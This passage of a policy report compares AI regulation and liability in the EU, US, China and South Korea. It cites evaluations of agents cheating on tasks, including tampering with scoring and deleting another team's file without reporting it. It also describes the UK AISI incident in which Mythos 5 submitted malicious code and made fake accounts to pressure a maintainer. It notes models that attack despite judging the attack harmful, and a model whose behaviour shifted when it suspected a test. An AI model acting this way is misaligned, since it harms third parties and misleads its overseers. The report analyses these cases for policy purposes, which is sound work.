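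The AI security company Gray Swan compares models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

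OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Every model faced the same scenarios, so differences between the models must explain most of a gap this wide. Small gaps are weaker evidence that models differ, because the estimates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

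The ranking also applies to only one kind of fault. Gray Swan separately tested indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. On that test, Google's newest models were among the strongest. A purchasing agent that reads suppliers' websites needs to do well on both. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to developers. The tracker compares models, not ways of deploying them, so it can't show how much a spending limit or a human supervisor would help.

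Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Aligning AI Teams*, keeping the model the same and changing how the agents worked together. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

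The agents could not meet both the safety and cost goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a program that treated only 27 of those and discharged everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient. The share of sepsis cases the program caught therefore measured how far the agents had put safety before cost.

The researchers gave this job to a single agent and then to a team of nine, all running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases the team's programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one point with the less capable Sonnet 4.6.

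The teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to repair it if they did notice. Each coder stuck to its own part. Across all the models, the single agent did 24 points better than the team, and the difference fell to 4 points once the researchers controlled for these three behaviours.

A group chat didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. It did help to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the project manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. The safety lead alone worked with only some models, and the specification alone helped modestly. Together they brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. In a second task,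 building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the combination worked for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

All five models were Anthropic's, and two of the four authors work there. The researchers used a Claude model to label the agents' behaviour and gave it the outcome of each run beforehand. This could have biased the labels, although the model had to quote evidence for each one. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

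The results are a problem for any rule that certifies a model by itself. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, in the recommender task, and a regulator who had tested it as a single agent couldn't have predicted either. But the results don't necessarily mean that the deployer, in the AI Act's sense, should be responsible. The safety lead exists only if whoever designs the agents' roles creates one. For the purchasing agent, that designer would be the software firm, which is the provider. The practice would be responsible for creating a safety lead only if it had assembled the team itself.

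### The Mythos 5 replays

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether changing the information an agent had would stop an attack. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise it ran 122 times in July 2026 with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it, but he didn't. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

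Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code. Agents on long tasks routinely replace their full history with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary to include evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be within the rules.

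With about four pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 pieces, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The seventh, Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but the researchers think this was partly because it more often reasoned that it might be in a test of its alignment.

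So telling the agent the facts, the easiest thing for a deployer to do, had almost no effect, while an explicit ban worked most of the time. This is a good argument for duties on developers, since only they can change how Mythos 5 responds to what it reads. Newer models aren't always better in this respect. In simulations before its release, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

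The replays began after the model had settled on its plan, so they may understate how much the same evidence would have helped earlier. The filters were off, so a customer's version might have stopped the attack. The model's surroundings mattered as much as the model itself, because without internet access Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Likewise, a €300 limit enforced by the bank would have worked better for the purchasing agent than the manager's instruction.

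### Compensation under EU law

The AI Act has no rules on compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on the subject. One would have made it easier to sue over carelessness involving AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that the carelessness had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw this proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later withdrew it. A victim who blames a careless deployer therefore has to rely on ordinary national fault rules.

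The other proposal became the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the product, so a victim could probably sue the model's developer as well as the firm that sells the agent.

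A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. This test suits agents better than one based on the provider's declared purpose. Courts must also consider what the product may learn after the sale and how it affects other products it is likely to be used with.

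Suppose an agent that manages the heating in a man's home turns it off in January and he suffers hypothermia. He can't examine the model, but if he makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The court must presume that the agent was defective if the company refuses, if the agent broke a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the case is still too technical for him to prove, he only has to show that a defect was likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

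Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first supplied the product. That defence no longer works if the manufacturer controls the software and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A company that replaces the model behind its heating agent would therefore be liable for faults in the new one.

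The directive does not cover non-commercial open-source software, so a volunteer who publishes a heating program is not liable to the man. But a company that builds the program into an agent and sells it is liable for the program's defects too. It is less clear whether a developer like Moonshot counts as commercial when it gives away a model's weights. Moonshot also sells access to the same model, which weakens any claim that publishing the weights is non-commercial.

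Governments have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft of a new Product Liability Act in September 2025. If a country is late, the man can't rely on the directive against a company, because EU directives don't directly bind private parties. But the court would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive, as far as the wording of that law allows. Agents put on the market before 9 December remain under the old rules, which didn't clearly cover software.

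### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the United States, state courts and legislatures largely decide what counts as a product. The best-known ruling on AI came in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed in October 2024 against Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after becoming deeply attached to one of its characters. She also sued Google, arguing that it had helped develop the technology.

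In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas and expressions in the conversations. She also let a claim go forward against Google as a supplier of a component, and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

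The distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to a chatbot because its design largely determines what it says. It should be easier to apply to an agent. If an agent deletes a customer's files or shuts off the heating, the customer is complaining about an action, and the company would struggle to present that action as the expression of an idea.

But Conway's ruling was a trial court's decision on whether the case could go ahead. It doesn't bind other courts, and no jury ever decided whether the app was defective, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. Other plaintiffs have made similar arguments. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in California, claiming among other things that ChatGPT was defectively designed. The next month, Senators Dick Durbin and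 Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

### Who pays the €3,480?

Neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive helps the architecture practice much. Its purchasing agent isn't high-risk, so the software firm didn't have to assess it, keep logs or let a person overrule it. The model's developer may have duties concerning systemic risk, but those are about weapons and cyberattacks, not overspending. The Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, even if the agent was plainly defective.

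Rules on payments and contracts apply whether or not the payer uses an agent. Under the EU's payment services rules, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, and a record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough. But if the manager gave the agent the practice's bank login, the bank will probably argue that she authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. Banks can also exclude much of this protection in their contracts with businesses.

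The same rules might have stopped the payment. They require customers to confirm most online payments with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and each confirmation is valid only for that amount and that recipient. If the manager's phone had shown a payment of €3,480, she could have refused it. An agent that pays unattended depends on exceptions to this requirement, such as the one for some corporate payment systems.

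The practice might instead try to get out of the contract with the supplier. It can't simply blame the agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for giving a passenger wrong advice about fares, and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Under the United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting, the other party can't rely on an automated system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the practice's agent had mentioned the monthly limit to the supplier's agent, the practice could argue that the supplier should have known. The model law applies only in countries that have adopted it. A private customer would have a simpler remedy, since EU law lets consumers cancel most online purchases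 within 14 days.

That leaves a claim against the software firm, which depends on the practice's contract with the firm and on what went wrong. The model may have misread the limit, the firm may have failed to enforce it in ordinary code, or the supplier may have hidden instructions on its website. The practice can hardly tell which of these happened without a record of what the agent read and did, and of which model version was running. AAIF recommends keeping such records and requiring a person's approval for actions that affect people's money. The software firm could prevent overspending most cheaply, because a few lines of code outside the model can block any payment above €300. The AI Act doesn't require the firm to add this cap, so unless the contract does, the practice may well have to pay for a year's toner.

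## What has the United States tried?

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so an American architecture practice whose agent overspent would also have to rely on its contracts. The states have written their own laws, some for developers of the largest models and others for companies that make decisions with AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report on bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest bills failed, while milder ones that resemble existing industry practice became law.

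### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, was the best-known failure. Besides writing a safety plan, developers would have had to keep the ability to shut down any covered model they controlled, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued violators. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm a16z opposed the bill.

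Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a rule for the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, because it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

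SB 1047 was about weapons and cyberattacks, so the objection about settings is weaker than it would be against a bill about discrimination, where the harm depends on who uses the model and for what. A supermarket's recipe chatbot may be a basic use, but someone who gets past its safeguards can use the same model that a security company uses to look for software flaws.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of where a model is used. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have let the state sue over a model that was too dangerous, whereas SB 53 makes developers publish their plans for managing the danger and follow them. So Newsom probably vetoed SB 1047 more because of the liability it imposed than because of which models it covered.

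### The case for regulating use

A few months after the veto, Matt Perault of a16z, which invests in AI startups, made the general argument in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He points out that no single law governs how computers are built, but anyone who commits a crime with one is liable. Similarly, the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer and doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers. In the 1990s, lawmakers regulated browsers and websites but not the protocols beneath them, including the ones that carry web pages and email.

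Perault also argues that rules on development would leave consumers with fewer products to choose from, because startups can't assign dozens of lawyers to a complicated rulebook as large companies can. He adds that such rules do little to help victims directly, since a fraudster is liable for fraud however the engineers trained the model. He would rather give prosecutors technical training and help agencies share information so that they can enforce existing laws.

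The hammer is a poor example, since a manufacturer has to pay if a badly made head flies off and hurts someone. American law also regulates in detail how cars and medicines are made. The point about startups is much weaker now, because later laws and bills reserve their heaviest duties for companies with hundreds of millions in revenue or billions in AI spending. Perault's argument works best for fraud, discrimination and fake intimate images, where there is a culprit to find and a victim whom a court can compensate. It works much less well for an attack on a power grid by someone who can't be found.

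Rules on use also have a drawback that Perault doesn't discuss. Only a few companies train the largest models, but a rule on hiring with AI applies to every employer that uses AI to hire, including many that know nothing about the software. Regulating so many employers proved unpopular in Colorado.

A different objection concerns free speech. American courts presume that the government may not make people ask permission before they publish something, and some have applied this presumption to software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that this licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but in 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects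 source code.

A developer could argue that publishing weights is no different from publishing source code. The government could reply that programmers read source code to learn how a program works, whereas nobody reads billions of weights, and people download them to run them. No appeals court appears to have decided the question. The developer's argument is strongest against a licence for open weights. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers is selling a service, and governments routinely license services.

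### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million, so a developer's duties depend on both the model and the company.

Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or warn an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect their weights and decide whether to release a model. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of the large developers. The EU's maximum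 for the same company would be €15 million.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. If lawmakers act before they understand the risks, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. Because the companies have most of the expertise, the law lets them design their own precautions, and government bodies then check their claims.

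So far the law has relied more on trusting companies than on checking them. It doesn't require outside audits or set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company with a vague framework has few commitments it could be penalised for breaking. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without a safeguard that its own framework seemed to call for. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguard didn't apply. As of early December, California doesn't appear to have penalised any company under the law.

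*Trust but Verify* accepts that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and a way to make sure it learns of enough serious incidents. The Hugging Face break-in supports the point about incidents, because SB 53 arguably didn't require OpenAI to report it. The report also leaves open how detailed the frameworks should be. Its contributors know the subject from government and industry. One now works at the state office that receives the incident reports, another at Anthropic, and one of its advisers at OpenAI.

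The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that loosened it and brought it close to SB 53. Once it takes effect, which is due to happen on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

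Illinois passed its own version, SB 315, in 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The effects of these three states' laws are hard to measure. The same few companies come under all three, and a framework that OpenAI publishes for California is also available to people in Texas, so nobody can compare a state that has the rules with one that doesn't. Comparing over time is also difficult, because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required it. The law made a voluntary practice a legal duty, which matters most if a company later wants to stop.

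### Colorado changes what it regulates

Colorado's first AI law, from 2024, was the closest American counterpart to the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. It aimed to prevent discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and loans. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law would have required companies that built or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care, and it also called for yearly impact assessments.

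Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Legislators spent two years and three sessions trying to amend it (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026), and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The old law had been due to start on 30 June (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Many in the technology industry had warned that it would drive companies away from the state, and critics also pointed to the costs for any company with staff or customers there (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the law, told CBS News (2026) that it had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps a little ahead of his time.

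The replacement drops the category of high-risk systems and instead applies when software that processes personal data "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone. An employer that ranks applicants with the CV-screening tool will have to tell them so. If it rejects someone, it will have to explain the result, let the person correct wrong data, and offer a meaningful human review. Developers still have to supply documentation, but the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments are gone.

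This is easier for employers to follow, and it gives applicants something they can use. But it drops the yearly assessment, which would have required employers to look for bias and was the part of the law most likely to uncover it. An applicant can correct a wrong date on her CV, but she can't see that the tool marks down everyone with a career gap. Discrimination law still applies, though the applicant would have to find the bias herself.

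The words "materially influence" will also cause disputes. A recruiter who reads only the top ten CVs in the ranking may believe she made the decision herself, even if she never considered the other 200 applicants.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If each missing notice counts as a separate violation, an employer that fails to notify 500 applicants could owe $10 million, far more than SB 53's maximum for a single violation by one of the largest AI developers.

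Colorado's AI law is due to start on 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Its effects should be easier to measure than those of the frontier laws, because employers are local. Within a few years, researchers could compare hiring in Colorado with hiring in neighbouring Utah.

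### The White House and the states

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, criticising Colorado's by name. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. Trump also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state's statute. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

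*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the administration's view of AI's dangers in the spring, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. For months before that, the White House had dismissed national security concerns and mostly tried to override state safety laws. In early June, Trump signed another order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline, which no state law could have done.

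Since then the administration has relied on promises. On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four points include independent audits and strong internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December the government's task force and the companies set deadlines, including the end of the month for the companies to hire outside safety auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

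These promises apply to the company rather than to any model, and they came much faster than a statute could have. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses a deadline risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. In September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, had already told the Senate that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. It wanted binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

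### Bills in Congress

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the bill would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years while leaving laws on use and deployment alone. The draft would have divided federal and state power along the line between regulating models and regulating their use. Federal rules would have overridden SB 53 and the laws of New York and Illinois, while Colorado could have kept its rules on decisions.

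This division makes some sense, because a developer sells the same model in all 50 states, whereas hiring and lending are local. But some laws fall on both sides. For example, a state might require chatbots to stop encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. That is a rule on a deployed product, but the company might have to retrain the model to comply.

Advocates of safety rules objected mainly to the loss of state laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override state AI laws so broadly.

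Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of requirements. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also need a published framework and a yearly audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which can inspect their records at any time. The bill therefore covers developers based on the models they train, with more requirements for larger companies.

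If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to give the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order.

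Anthropic got none of this in June. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. This limit might not prevent a repeat, though, since an official who relied on the danger of foreign access could argue that it doesn't apply.

The bill's safety benchmark is loose. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, where a catastrophe means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A sufficiently useful model could therefore pass despite a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe. Developers would pay the verifiers who make this judgement, which is presumably why the bill has a congressional watchdog report every year on whether the verifiers are still independent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the July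 bill, also notes that the bill dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Without it, an employee could be fired for reporting a danger to the government.

The July version still barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reports for frontier developers. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor. The table shows that two newer bills don't override stronger state laws either, and compares them with a draft that Senate negotiators discussed in September.

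| Proposal | Who would test the models | Power to stop a model | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Licensed independent organisations | Emergency orders | Stronger state laws stay | Introduced in July; revised in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block release | Stronger state laws stay | Discussion draft |
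| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | Stronger state laws stay | Introduced in the Senate |
| Senate negotiators' draft | In dispute | The government can block release, and the company can go to court | Overrides them | No text published as of September |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Under the draft, evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before it went on sale, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face would have had a much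 clearer claim against OpenAI under such a rule than under existing law.

The draft would also let CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved in AI research. Such rules would regulate how models are built, which advocates of regulating use want to leave alone. Hashim and colleagues think the provision would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

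Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for advanced models. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalise what the Trump administration already does. The MONITOR Act is also the bill most open to the free-speech objection, at least when applied to developers who want to publish their models' weights.

Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks on the September draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays Reuters' account that developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to ask for proof that developers had taken reasonable steps. That would revive the central idea of SB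 1047, this time with the Republican Senate leader's involvement.

### The next Congress

None of these proposals is law, and all will expire when the current Congress ends. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which convenes in January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers, but a bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

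Members of Congress have said more about their ambitions than about particular bills. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, are launching a House caucus on AI safety, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Whitesides rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee of both chambers like the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause on advanced AI. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that Congress will ever regulate companies that fund its members' campaigns.

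Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, the government's evaluators might not be inside the companies until July 2028.

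## What do China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom add?

Since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect, China has required tests of AI models before the public can use them, but only for services offered to the Chinese public. The US Congress is still debating whether to require such tests. South Korea has had a general AI law since January 2026. Japan and the United Kingdom have no binding rules for models themselves, although their regulators have dealt with some of the same companies.

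### China regulates the service

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, through an app or a programming interface. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. Under the Measures, a Chinese developer can therefore train a model, test how well it hacks and use it in-house for years without telling anyone. The Measures would not have covered a Chinese equivalent of the prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

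Before a company launches a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means almost any public chatbot, it has to carry out a security assessment and file the result with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A 2024 technical document lists 31 risks the company should test for, from subversive content to discrimination and breaches of trade secrets. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, draws a sample of at least 1,000, and needs acceptable answers to 90% of the sample. Its model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

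The CAC's provincial office then checks the file and tests the service before the national office decides. By the end of 2024 the CAC had completed filings for 302 services. A company that builds an app on a model with a completed filing goes through a simpler registration. The 2024 document also told companies that build on another company's model to choose one with a filing, which keeps most foreign models out of Chinese consumer products. If a foreign company offers a non-compliant service directly, the CAC can have it blocked.

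This is a real check before release, and the CAC is the only body in this comparison that has one. But it mostly tests what a chatbot writes, so a model could pass all three sets of questions and still be very good at hacking into banks. The pass marks are also open to Stanovsky and colleagues' objection about formatting.

Two other sets of rules apply alongside the Measures. Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion, such as those that choose the next video in a feed, within ten working days of launch. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content with both a notice people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of what users upload and mark content that appears to come from AI. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home can leave out the labels,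 but a Chinese platform is still supposed to look for traces of AI in what they post.

The CAC can make a provider explain its training data, correct faults or suspend the service. In June 2025 it reported that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 products. It has also started writing rules for particular kinds of service. A December 2025 draft on companion chatbots would have required providers to issue reminders after two hours of continuous use and to have a human take over when a user talks about suicide.

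These duties stop at the service, and published weights such as Kimi K3's travel abroad without them.

China's planned safety standards could apply to a model before anyone offers it as a service, which the 2023 Measures deliberately avoid. In early November 2026 Chinese officials said they would write standards that run from development to deployment and speed up AI legislation. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), the planned law would cover data, computing power and algorithms as well as important applications, but officials gave no timetable.

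How much China's standards change will depend on whether they bind anyone. Some national standards are mandatory, such as the one on labels, while others are recommended, and companies may ignore those unless a regulator relies on them. The number of standards is a poor guide to whether they are binding. The industry ministry said in August that China had nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026). China has also led the development of 78 international AI standards, 49 of them for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). It has proposed an international guideline on generative AI as well, covering deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with corrupted data.

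### South Korea combines uses and computation

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its duties apply to "AI business operators", which include companies that develop AI and companies that build somebody else's model into their own product or service. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* ("Our company has to draw an 'AI map'"), gives the example of an online shop that connects an outside language model to its customer service chatbot.

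One group of duties depends on use and applies to high-impact AI, meaning systems in areas such as hiring, lending, healthcare, energy and transport that could seriously affect people's safety or basic rights. An operator has to review whether its product is high-impact before offering it, and can ask the science ministry for an official answer if unsure. A high-impact product needs a risk management plan, human oversight, documentation and a way to explain its results. The firm that sells the CV-screening tool would have to do all this, much as it would under the EU AI Act, but it wouldn't need a declaration of conformity or a CE mark.

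Another group of duties in South Korea depends on the model. The implementing decree sets a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation, the same as California's SB 53 and ten times the EU's. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of widespread, serious effects on people. Its operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life cycle, set up a system to respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. Unlike the European Commission, the ministry can't extend these duties to a model below the threshold.

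Operators of generative AI also have to tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces.

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects users in South Korea, and large foreign companies without an office there must appoint a local representative. The ministry can investigate an operator and order it to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won (about $20,000), about a fiftieth of what SB 53 allows for one violation. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none is likely before late January 2027. In the meantime, it investigates only in exceptional cases, such as a death.

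Amazon's cloud business has presented South Korea's emphasis on guidance over punishment as a reference for other countries, as 심 (2026) reports in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. The company sells AI services, so it has obvious reasons to prefer guidance. Ten months into the law, at an event in Seoul on 16 November, Kang Ji-won of the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee said that it was still unclear which companies had which duties, as 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. She also pointed to the lack of procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

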